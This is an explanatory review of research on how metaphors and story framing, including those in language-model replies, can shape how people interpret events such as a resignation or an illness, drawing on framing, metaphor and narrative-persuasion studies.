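# How metaphors and stories from language models shape users' interpretations of their experiences

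## What is metaphorical or narrative framing, and when is it unintended?

Metaphorical framing describes a subject in terms borrowed from something else, which makes some conclusions about it easier to reach than others. Narrative framing has a similar effect by arranging events into a story. People use both in ordinary conversation, and both also appear in the replies of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a user describes a quarrel, an illness or a job they left, the model may compare the event to something else or retell it with a beginning and a turning point. The user may then see the event differently, even though nobody intended to change their view. There is still little research on metaphors that models write about users' lives, and most of the concepts and much of the evidence come from older work on text that people wrote.

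### Metaphor

Using a metaphor means describing or understanding one thing in terms of another, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on metaphor. When someone is "swimming in" debt, debt is the target, the thing being described, and water is the source, the familiar thing used to describe it. Parts of the source often correspond to parts of the target. In "love is a journey", the partners correspond to travellers, their difficulties to obstacles on the road, and a break-up to the point where they go separate ways. Speakers say "we've hit some bumps in the road" and hardly notice that they are using a metaphor.

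A metaphor also has entailments, which are the conclusions it suggests. In the classic account, *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson (1980) wrote that if time is money, then it is also a limited resource and a valuable commodity, and so people speak of budgeting, investing and wasting it. They argued that every metaphor highlights some aspects of its target and hides others. Talk of ideas as people (a "brainchild", a theory "in its infancy") draws attention to how ideas begin and develop, and away from the fact that people buy and sell them. Lakoff and Johnson concluded that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights", and that people need several inconsistent metaphors to grasp any abstract concept. On this view, someone who hears only one metaphor for a hard month has a very partial description of it.

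Their larger claim, that human thought is itself metaphorical, remains in dispute. Critics object that it relies too heavily on evidence from language and describes the mental process only vaguely. In one rival theory, "my job is a jail" puts the job in the same category as jails, that of unpleasant, confining places. Another holds that people understand a new metaphor as an analogy and treat it as a category only once it has become familiar. In *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of metaphors for vaccines, Flusberg, Mackey and Semino (2024) acknowledge the debate but still find general agreement that metaphors play a critical part in communication and thinking, so the dispute matters less here.

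A metaphor can imply guilt. *Cancer experience in metaphors* (Liu, Semino and colleagues, 2024), a review of how patients and others talk about the disease, cites a finding about human-written descriptions of cancer. People who read about it as a battle attributed more guilt to a patient who did not recover than people who read about it as a journey. The review also warns against judging all battle metaphors alike, since a patient who calls herself a fighter may be expressing determination.

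### Frames and framing effects

Metaphor is one way of framing. In *Framing*, the political communication scholar Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do any or all of four things, which are to define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgement or recommend a remedy. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, their aggression as wrong, and support for the other side as the remedy.

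A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching page, gives the example of milk labelled either 96.5% fat free or 3.5% fat. Entman recounts the best-known experiment, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When told that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it.

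Such responses are not as clearly errors as the arithmetic suggests. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, argue that they are often sensible, because differently worded messages communicate different information. They also regard framing as unavoidable, since any message has to take some form. It follows that a chatbot cannot reply to a personal story without a frame, and that even a flat, literal reply has one. Researchers can, however, compare one wording with another. A frame in a text does not always influence the reader. Entman stressed that its influence depends on the reader's existing beliefs, which can lead them to overlook an emphatic message or remember a passing remark.

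### Narrative and narrative identity

In *Defining narrative*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Introduction to Narrative*, Abbott defines a narrative as the representation of an event or a series of events. By this definition, "I fell down" is a narrative, but "My dog has fleas" is a description because nothing happens in it. Some scholars require at least two events, or events with a causal link between them. Abbott keeps the minimal definition and treats causal stories as a more complex variety.

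He also separates the story (the events in their order) from the narrative discourse (how someone conveys them). A bank robber can recount the day from morning to dinner, or from dinner back to morning, and the listener reconstructs the same sequence. But the listener knows the events only through the telling and infers much of the rest. A retelling can therefore keep the same order of events and still add a motive or turning point that the first telling lacked.

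Metaphor and narrative can overlap. Lakoff and Johnson analysed war as a source concept for metaphor and found participants, stages, causes and a purpose, which together come close to a plot. Anyone who describes an argument as a war brings in some of that plot, in which there are opponents, an attack leads to a defence, and the conflict ends in victory, surrender or a truce.

People tell stories about their whole lives as well as about single events. In *Narrative Identity*, McAdams and McLean (2013) define narrative identity as a person's internalised and evolving life story, which joins a reconstructed past to an imagined future and gives life some unity and purpose. They report that people who find redemptive meaning in adversity tend to have better mental health, but leave open which causes which. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviewed 102 papers on human-computer interaction and found 30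 that treat the self as a life story. It notes that help from an AI system can change how an experience is interpreted in the resulting story. In its hypothetical example, a college applicant's AI-assisted essay links past experiences into a career story the applicant does not recognise. The review did not measure how often this happens.

### How a language model comes to write a metaphor

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. After this initial training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models. This second stage, called post-training, changes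 the style of replies across all conversations. If raters tend to prefer warm and vivid answers, such phrasing becomes more probable everywhere, including in replies to users whose circumstances the raters never saw. Nobody at the company chooses the specific metaphor that a particular user will read.

Language models may use metaphors even when asked for plain language. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) used models to generate literal paraphrases and found metaphors in the new sentences. The paper treats this as a sign that the models could not tell metaphorical from literal expressions, but calls for further research. Models have improved a great deal since, so the finding is better evidence that they can produce figurative wording without being asked than of how often they do so today.

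### An invented example: the resignation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I stopped answering my team for two weeks, then resigned." The user describes two events and a length of time, but gives no cause and assigns no blame. A model might answer that the user was an engine out of fuel, had escaped from a sinking ship, or was a field lying fallow (left unplanted for a season so that the soil recovers).

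| Image in the reply | Implied cause | Implied blame | Implied next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine out of fuel | Exhaustion: the work took more than the user had | Little for the user; perhaps some for whoever kept up the demands | Rest, then return to similar work |
| Escape from a sinking ship | A failing team or employer | Those in charge of the ship | Stay away and look for a sounder employer |
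| Field lying fallow | A natural need for a pause | Nobody | Wait, and expect new growth |

The two weeks of silence mean something different in each row. With the engine they are a symptom of breakdown, with the ship they are part of getting out, and with the field they are already the beginning of recovery. All three images describe the user kindly but draw little attention to the colleagues who spent those weeks waiting for answers. In the ship image the colleagues are at least still aboard, but a user who thinks of the episode as a fallow season has little reason to consider writing to them.

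Users would probably notice the engine metaphor least. Lakoff and Johnson list "running out of steam" among everyday expressions that describe the mind as a machine, so a tired person may read the metaphor as a literal description.

A reply can produce a similar change without a striking image. For example, a model might write, "First you went quiet. In the quiet you saw that you had to go, and you went." This retelling keeps the user's order of events but adds a motive and presents the silence as a period of reflection, which it may not have been. A literal version would be, "You stopped replying to your team for two weeks, and then you resigned."

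The user may later tell a friend, "I was out of fuel." Reusing the model's metaphor or plot in one's own account is called uptake. It may show that the phrase was memorable, but it may also affect how the user understands the experience. People who adapt a message for an audience tend to remember and judge its subject afterwards in line with what they wrote. For this reason, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of temporary shifts in people's value priorities after conversations with language models, treats reused model wording as a possible channel of influence. The study is about values, and borrowed metaphors may or may not work the same way.

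### Who intended what

Whether an influence is unintended depends on who intended what. The developer may have intended replies to sound warm, and the user who resigned may have wanted sympathy or help with a letter. If the sinking-ship metaphor leads that user to hold the employer responsible, and neither the developer nor the user was aiming at that conclusion, the influence is unintended.

Another company can stand between the developer and the user. If the company behind a coaching app instructs the model to present every setback as growth, that company intended the fallow field metaphor, or something like it, even if the model's developer did not. A user who asks for a metaphor also intends it, though perhaps not the shift in blame that comes with it. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can intend anything, but the definition does not depend on the answer. Entman wrote that even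 human communicators can make framing judgements unconsciously.

An unintended effect can still be foreseeable. If a developer learns that the model's most common metaphors shift blame away from users, and changes nothing, the developer still isn't aiming for that effect but has good reason to expect it.

Deliberate persuasion differs from unintended framing because someone chooses the conclusion before the words. For example, an employer might set up a chatbot to talk staff out of resigning. Experiments with such text show what models can do when instructed, but are only indirect evidence about their ordinary replies.

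Framing differs from a false statement in that it is harder to check. Someone can check whether "Your employer was about to go bankrupt" is true. "You got off a sinking ship" may leave the user with much the same belief, but it makes no claim definite enough to refute. The boundary is not clean, particularly if Flusberg and colleagues are right that changing the frame often changes the information.

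Framing differs from agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy. Agreement starts from a view the user has already stated. In the resignation example, the model supplied an interpretation when the user had offered none. If the user had written that a bad manager drove them out, a model that said the same would have been agreeing. Framing and agreement are harder to tell apart in long conversations, where a model can pick up a user's hints and turn them into a story.

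A related literature studies metaphors about AI and other technologies. Bullock, Landay and Bernstein (2026), in *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design*, collected 554 metaphors that people used for ChatGPT, Twitter and YouTube and compared them with the platforms' descriptions of themselves. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) explores interface images such as a parrot on the user's shoulder, a reminder that the system's language is imitative. The target of these metaphors is the technology, whereas in the resignation example the model provides the source and the target is a part of the user's life.

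### Control groups and standardised effects

To learn whether a metaphor or story changed people's judgement, researchers need to compare people who read it with people who did not. They randomly assign participants either to the text that contains it or to a control group, which ideally reads a literal version with the same facts and tone. In the vaccine study, Flusberg and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States health messages written either with or without extended metaphors. Attitudes to vaccines became slightly more favourable in both groups, by a similar amount, so without the literal group the metaphors would have looked effective.

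Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose readers of the sinking-ship reply rate the employer's blame 0.3 points higher on average than readers of the literal reply, on a scale where the SD is 1.5 points. The effect is 0.2 SDs, which is small by a common rule of thumb. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the sinking-ship group would rate the blame above the literal group's average, compared with 50% if the image had made no difference.

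## How do metaphors and stories change what people infer?

The vaccine metaphors that Flusberg and colleagues tested did no better than plain wording, but other metaphors have changed what readers concluded, and in some experiments a single word was enough. Two theories from the early 1980s explain how this could happen, and a dispute about one set of experiments on crime shows roughly how large the effect is. People wrote the texts in all of this research, so it supports conclusions about chatbot replies only by analogy.

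### How relations carry over from source to target

Lakoff and Johnson's conceptual metaphor theory holds that an expression such as "my life is on the right track" reflects a standing link in the mind between two areas of knowledge, in this case life and travel. The area a metaphor draws on usually comes from bodily experience or daily routine. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023), a study of fraud warnings in China, describes the link behind this expression, in which choices in life correspond to branching paths and progress to forward movement. Someone who hears the expression can then reason about a career using what they know about travel, for instance that a lost traveller should go back to the path.

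The psychologist Dedre Gentner described the process in more detail in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), a theory of analogy that she later applied to metaphor. She separated the attributes of a thing (the sun is yellow and hot) from the relations between things (the sun attracts the planets, and they revolve around it). When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, students should carry over the relations but not the attributes, inferring that electrons revolve around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner also proposed that people prefer relations that form a connected system, especially a causal one, to isolated facts. She called this preference systematicity.

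Applied to the sentence "Crime is a virus", the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The reader recalls how viruses work. A virus passes from person to person, poor hygiene helps it to spread, and a vaccine keeps people from catching it.
2. The reader pairs the parts that play similar roles. Crime takes the place of the virus, and offenders take the place of infected people.
3. The pairing brings out relations that hold on both sides. Each spreads through a town and harms its residents.
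4. The reader fills gaps in the target from the source. A vaccine prevents infection, so something should prevent people from turning to crime, and schooling or jobs are plausible candidates.
5. The reader checks the result against other knowledge and drops whatever makes no sense. Nobody expects to find crime under a microscope.

The entailment appears in the fourth step. The text never states it, so the reader has done some of the reasoning and may regard the conclusion as their own. With "crime is a beast", the same steps lead to a different conclusion, because people deal with a dangerous animal by hunting and caging it. In the resignation example, they lead a user from an engine out of fuel to the idea that they need rest.

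In Lakoff and Johnson's theory, a metaphorical expression activates a link that already exists between two concepts, whereas in Gentner's, the reader builds the link by comparing them, at least while the metaphor is new. Under either theory, two metaphors for the same problem should lead people to different solutions.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of this prediction is *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). The researchers first asked 28 people what to do about a real virus infecting a city or a real beast preying on one. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to investigate its source and prevent its spread, and everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. They used these answers to sort proposals for reducing crime into social reform (tackling root causes, poverty or poor education) and enforcement (more police,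 more jails, harsher penalties).

They then gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. The statistics were the same for everyone, but one version described crime as a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking" in its neighbourhoods, and the other described it as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Enforcement was the more popular answer in both groups, but by a much wider margin among those who had read about a beast. Four further experiments, with adults recruited online, changed where the metaphor appeared and what readers had to do. The table gives the share of each group that favoured enforcement.

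| Where the metaphor appeared | What readers did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In phrases throughout the report | Proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| In one word of the first sentence | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Only in a separate word task beforehand | Proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| In one word of the first sentence | Chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| In one word of the last sentence | Chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

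A single noun therefore produced a gap of 17 percentage points in people's proposals. Many of those readers had asked for more police, which could mean either prevention or punishment. Thibodeau and Boroditsky sorted these answers using a follow-up question about the role of a police officer, and the gap widened to 22 points (59% against 37%).

The two null results in the table help explain the effect. In the word task, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The synonym task made no difference, so having an animal or a disease in mind is apparently not enough. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence, where it should have been freshest in memory. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that readers use a metaphor to interpret whatever follows it. The report contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened",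 which suggest one thing about an infection and another about a predator, and a reader who meets the metaphor last has already interpreted them without it. This conclusion about order is less secure than the comparisons within each experiment, because it comes from comparing two separate experiments with fewer than 200 people each.

A small effect could grow through what readers choose to investigate. When given that choice, readers tended to ask for information that fitted the metaphor they had seen. If they then read only about police and prisons, they would find more reasons to think about crime in those terms. The experiment ended once readers had chosen, so it did not show whether this happens.

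Few readers picked the metaphor when the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most. Only 3% of the students did, as did 7%, 15% and 10% of the readers in the three online experiments that included a metaphor. Most picked the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky call the metaphor's influence covert, but the question is an imperfect test of awareness, since a reader can notice a metaphor and still rank a rising murder rate above it. In later experiments with the same report, about 65% of readers could fill in the blank with the metaphor or a close synonym, so many evidently notice it even though few say it shaped their opinion. Those who remembered it were no more likely than the others to choose a policy that matched it.

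### Failed replications and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, which reran the study with a literal control, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions of the report without its other figurative phrases, in case those had been supporting the opening metaphor. Participants ranked five policies from a 2013 follow-up by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement measures. They analysed answers from 253 people in the Netherlands and groups of 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States.

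The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, the average score on the scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the literal version. Steen and colleagues ran this larger experiment because, as they acknowledged, the first three had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect.

Reading the crime report did change people's opinions, whichever version they read. In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading it, and the average enforcement score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch readers and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans.

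In *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015), Reijnierse and colleagues tested whether a metaphor has more influence when it extends over more sentences. They ran one experiment for each metaphor, with 354 and 361 people, and asked participants to rate how effective various policies would be. In one experiment, the ratings leaned towards policies that fitted the metaphor, after controlling for political affiliation. In the other, there was a trend towards policies that did not fit. They conclude that the effects of metaphorical framing may be subtler than researchers had assumed.

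Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that much of the disagreement depended on how one of the five policies was classified. Both teams had counted developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach as enforcement, because raters in the earlier research had placed it slightly on that side, at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). New raters in 2014 put it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the policy to the reform category and combined data from the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with data from a new one of their own. Enforcement was then the first choice of 34.0% of those who had read about a beast and 29.6% of those who had read about a virus. Under the old classification, the virus readers in the same data had chosen enforcement slightly more often than the beast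 readers.

A result is weak evidence if it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer, even though independent raters supported the reclassification. A further experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it left out the disputed policy. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and educational reform, and 61% of the beast group preferred patrols, compared with 53% of the virus group. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039) and less than half the size of the gap among the students in 2011.

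The metaphors' effect also shrank relative to that of political affiliation. In 2011, the metaphors moved opinions by about twice the difference between Republicans and other Americans. In 2015, the researchers estimated that the metaphors accounted for 5 to 7 points and political affiliation for 10 to 20. The entry *Metaphors We Think With* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a German-language replication by Christmann and Göhring (2016) as successful. Together, the crime studies support a real but small effect, well below the one that made them famous.

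The two sides also disagreed about the literal control. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that people rate "Crime is a problem" as milder and much more ordinary than either metaphor, so being literal is not the only way it differs from them. A "horrific problem" comes close in severity but still sounds more conventional. Finding a fair literal version is difficult in any study of framing.

### Pooled effect sizes

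Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also find small effects. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) compared metaphorical with literal messages and found an overall correlation of r = 0.07 between metaphor use and attitude change, where 0 would mean that metaphor made no difference. A later analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found r = 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.12. With two groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.14 and 0.18 standard deviations.

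*Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) describes the pooled effects of metaphor as small and heterogeneous. In some of the studies it cites, metaphors persuaded readers, while in others they had no effect or made a text less persuasive. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled experiments with 34,783 participants in total. It notes that earlier overviews had concentrated on individual metaphorical words and largely left out studies in which a whole concept served as the frame.

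These analyses also address a somewhat different question from the crime experiments. A typical persuasion study gives both groups the same argument, with or without metaphors, and measures how far they agree with it. The crime experiments gave readers a report on Addison that contained no argument for any policy, and measured which policy they arrived at. A metaphor can make an argument more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the metaphor's entailments. Sopory and Dillard reviewed six explanations for why metaphors persuade, including that readers enjoy them, that they make the writer seem more credible, and that readers of metaphors think of fewer counterarguments.

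The first experiment by Ahrens and colleagues shows one way metaphors can persuade, which is by improving readers' opinion of the text. They gave 331 people an opinion article in favour of sending United Nations troops into a fictional conflict. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the text's clarity, accuracy and similar qualities at 5.63 when it contained novel metaphors and at 5.28 when it was literal. Those who thought better of the text also thought better of the policy. A chatbot that describes a resignation as an escape from a sinking ship is usually not arguing for anything, so the relevant effect is on what the user infers, which fewer experiments have measured.

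### When effects appear and when they vanish

Metaphors seem to have less influence on people who already know what they think. The fraud study describes an experiment by Landau and colleagues (2014) on a corporate bankruptcy. People who read about it as a car crash blamed the company's chief executive more than people who read a literal account, but the difference was smaller among those who felt confident in their knowledge of bankruptcies. In the fraud study itself, a war metaphor made telecom fraud seem more serious than a plain description did, but only to participants who had no experience of such fraud, either directly or through a relative or close friend. In the crime experiments of 2011, 63% of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49% of answers from Republicans, which is about what chance would produce.

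It is hard to say what this means for people talking about their own lives. A user who has resigned from a job knows the facts better than anyone else, which should make them harder to influence. But they may not have decided what the two weeks of silence meant, and a metaphor supplies an interpretation.

A metaphor's effect also depends on how the policy options are described. In *Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion*, Thibodeau (2016) extended the metaphor of crime as a virus by describing social reforms as "treatments". This strengthened the metaphor's effect, but extending the metaphor did nothing when the wording didn't fit the policy, as in a proposal to "treat" crime with a larger police force. Readers evidently followed the metaphor's logic as well as its vocabulary.

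The evidence on length is inconsistent. The war metaphor in the fraud study had an effect as a single word in a short warning, but not when the researchers spread several metaphors over a longer warning. Steen and colleagues found no difference between reports with and without supporting metaphors. Ahrens and colleagues found that novel metaphors improved judgements of the policy through the perceived quality of the text in a 310-word article, but through enjoyment in a 159-word article.

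People can also recognise what a metaphor implies if they see an alternative beside it. In the 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked one group to compare the two crime metaphors, and that group correctly linked the virus to reform and the beast to enforcement. The other groups saw only one metaphor, as chatbot users usually do, and rarely identified it as an influence.

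### Battles, journeys and illness

Illness is much closer than crime in an invented city to what people discuss with a chatbot. *Emotional Implications of Metaphor* (Hendricks, Demjén and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments and is the source of the finding, cited in the review by Liu, Semino and colleagues, that battle metaphors for cancer imply more guilt. Participants who read about the illness as a journey thought it more likely that the patient could make peace with the situation.

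Structure mapping gives a plausible explanation. A battle has a winner and a loser, and its outcome depends partly on how hard each side fights, so a patient who does not recover corresponds to a fighter who lost and perhaps should have fought harder. A journey has no opponent and can end in more than one acceptable place.

Hendricks and colleagues ruled out simple word association as the cause, as the crime researchers had with their synonym task, and extended the comparison to a person with depression. When participants wrote afterwards, they tended to repeat the metaphor they had read and develop it further. Humans had written the text, and participants read it once, briefly.

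The participants estimated how someone else would feel, so the experiments do not measure how guilty patients feel. A patient who hears "battle" from a doctor, or uses the word about themselves, may react differently. The results still suggest how friends and relatives might come to expect certain feelings from a patient.

Metaphors for depression can also affect what people think of a treatment. In *Embodied Metaphor and Abstract Problem Solving*, Keefer and colleagues (2014) presented depression as being physically "down". Readers then thought more highly of a medication that would "lift" a patient's mood. This resembles Thibodeau's result with the crime policies, where people also favored a solution that matched the metaphor for the problem. A figure of speech could therefore affect a medical decision without adding any information about the drug.

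Research on war metaphors for illness has produced mixed results. Ahrens and colleagues cite studies that link them to a more positive view of patients, but also to fatalistic beliefs and to depression in patients. These findings are compatible because one metaphor has several implications. Describing a patient as a fighter suggests both that they are admirable and that they can lose. Whether "battle" helps or harms someone probably depends on which implication they take from it, and that may change if the illness gets worse.

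### Absorption in stories

A story can change beliefs without comparing a source to a target. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that it does so by absorbing the reader. In this state, which they named transportation, attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the story's events. They measured it with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether readers could picture the events, whether their minds wandered, and whether they wanted to know how the story ended.

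In Green and Brock's main experiments, people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need tighter supervision. The story contained no argument about psychiatric care, and readers generalised from one vivid case. When asked to mark passages that rang false, more absorbed readers marked fewer. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference.

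Green and Brock offered several reasons why this might happen. An absorbed reader has little attention left for counterarguments and may not want to interrupt the story to make them. Imagined events can also feel somewhat like personal experience, and readers who grow attached to a character tend to adopt that character's views. Someone who reads a chatbot's version of their own life has lived through the events and is already attached to the main character. That might make absorption easier, but the reader also knows what happened, so they should notice more easily when something in the story is false.

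Some of the evidence linking absorption to belief is correlational, so it doesn't show which causes which. People who already distrust psychiatric patients may find a story about a dangerous one more gripping. Experiments that assign some people to read a story avoid this problem. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the results of such experiments in *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* and found that stories moved readers towards the views they contained. The correlations were 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and, in five studies, 0.23 for behaviour. The effects on beliefs and attitudes are about 0.35 to 0.39 standard deviations.

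These effects are about twice as large as the pooled effects of metaphor, but the two are not directly comparable. The metaphor studies compare two versions of the same message, whereas part of a story's influence comes from the information in it. The closest equivalent for stories would be to compare a story with a plain list of the same events. That comparison is also more relevant to a chatbot's retelling, because the user supplied the events and the model mainly added the narrative form.

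*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (Van Laer and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of transportation, covering 132 effect sizes from 76 articles. More absorbed audiences had stronger emotional responses, fewer critical thoughts, and attitudes and intentions closer to those of the story. This agrees with Green and Brock's account but has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect.

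### Retelling a life as a hero's journey

In all of these experiments, people read about someone else. For *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life*, Rogers and colleagues (2023) asked people to retell their own lives. The hero's journey is a masterplot, a story template widely shared in a culture. The researchers found it in works as different as *Beowulf* and *Harry Potter* and reduced it to seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation, and a legacy that benefits others.

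The first three of their eight studies were correlational. The researchers developed a questionnaire to measure how much people's life stories contain the seven elements, and gave it to online participants and to older adults from a community sample. People whose stories had more of the elements also reported more meaning in life. As with the redemptive stories in McAdams and McLean's review, the correlation does not show which causes which.

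The later studies tested the causal direction with a restorying exercise. Participants answered prompts about elements of their own lives and then connected their answers into a story. They reported more meaning in life than people in the control conditions. A further study attributed the gain to both thinking about important elements of one's life and joining them into a coherent narrative. The last study found that the exercise also made participants more resilient to life's challenges.

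In one of the experiments, people who did the exercise also perceived more meaning in an ambiguous grammar task unrelated to their lives. Rogers and colleagues treat this as a sign that the benefit extends beyond the life story, but it could equally mean that the exercise makes people more likely to see patterns in general, including ones that are not there. The research focused on meaning and resilience, and a story can improve both without describing what happened more accurately.

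The template would turn the two weeks of silence before the resignation into a challenge and the departure into a transformation. The colleagues would have to be allies or part of the challenge, since the plot has few other roles, and neither quite fits people who were waiting for an answer. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the prompts, but participants chose which events counted as the challenge and who counted as an ally, and they could leave out whatever seemed untrue to them. When a language model writes the retelling, it makes those choices first, and the user sees them only in the finished story.

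## Which metaphors and plots do language models favour, and why?

When researchers ask language models for metaphors, the models reuse the same few images, and their stories resemble one another far more than stories by different people do. Most of this evidence comes from metaphors and short fiction written on request. It shows what models produce most readily, but only indirectly indicates what they write when a user describes an experience such as resigning from a job. Few studies have measured the figurative language in ordinary replies.

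### Recurring images

In two studies, language models asked for a metaphor about time most often compared it to a river. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 50 times each and reported a large group of answers around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 more recent models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several images). Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from a different set of models. They found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, so the two teams disagree about the second group.

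Time is an extreme case, since the answers about it were among the least varied for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

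In one small study, *Brain metaphors generated by humans and large language models* (2026), 61 people and eight chat systems were given the same prompts about the brain, and both groups relied heavily on the image of a computer. Models may favour an image because it is common in the culture. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found something similar when it asked for metaphors from particular cultures. For death in India, 17 of 20 answers described a clay pot that shatters and releases its air into the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. For success in India, which has no single image as well known, the answers ranged from stepwells to musical training.

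The main comparison of metaphors in ordinary answers is an old one. In *A Comparative Analysis of Metaphorical Cognition in ChatGPT and Human Minds*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran metaphor-detection software on answers that people and an early version of ChatGPT gave to about 24,000 questions. The most common pairings of source and target overlapped considerably, except in medicine, where the two top-ten lists had nothing in common. People used a wider range of pairings overall, which is partly to be expected when many people are compared with one system. The difference is still relevant because many people now get answers from the same system.

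### Tidy plots and stated morals

The evidence on plots is stronger because it includes human stories. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, took 10,272 published short stories, had a model work out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether the narrator comments on its theme. Its answers agreed well with those of human readers on a sample. Some of the largest differences were these:

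| Feature of the story | Models | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations and metaphors | 81% | 38% |

These habits affect the storytelling as well as the wording. When Russell and colleagues edited 278 stories by Gemini to remove clichés and overwritten passages, software that used only narrative features could still distinguish them from human stories almost as well as before.

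Earlier studies described model stories as too cheerful. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites work on older models whose stories were uniformly positive and rather calm. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in models' science fiction had mostly positive relationships and little drama. Newer results suggest that the endings are better described as resolved than as happy. In the StoryScope collection, Gemini's stories had the bleakest settings of any source and the tidiest endings.

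*CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters, also found that models tend to tie up loose ends. The models' characters were more stylised and symbolic than those of human writers. The paper suggests that such characters help to convey a moral lesson, but it includes no test of this.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, measured how similar whole narratives are. They took 44 prompts from an online writing forum, along with stories people had posted in reply, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. An automated method, which agreed with human judges 82% of the time, then compared a reference story with two candidates and picked the one with the closer narrative. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the method picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference was written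 by a person and the candidates were by another person and a model, it picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so it usually judged a human story to be closer to a model's story than to another person's.

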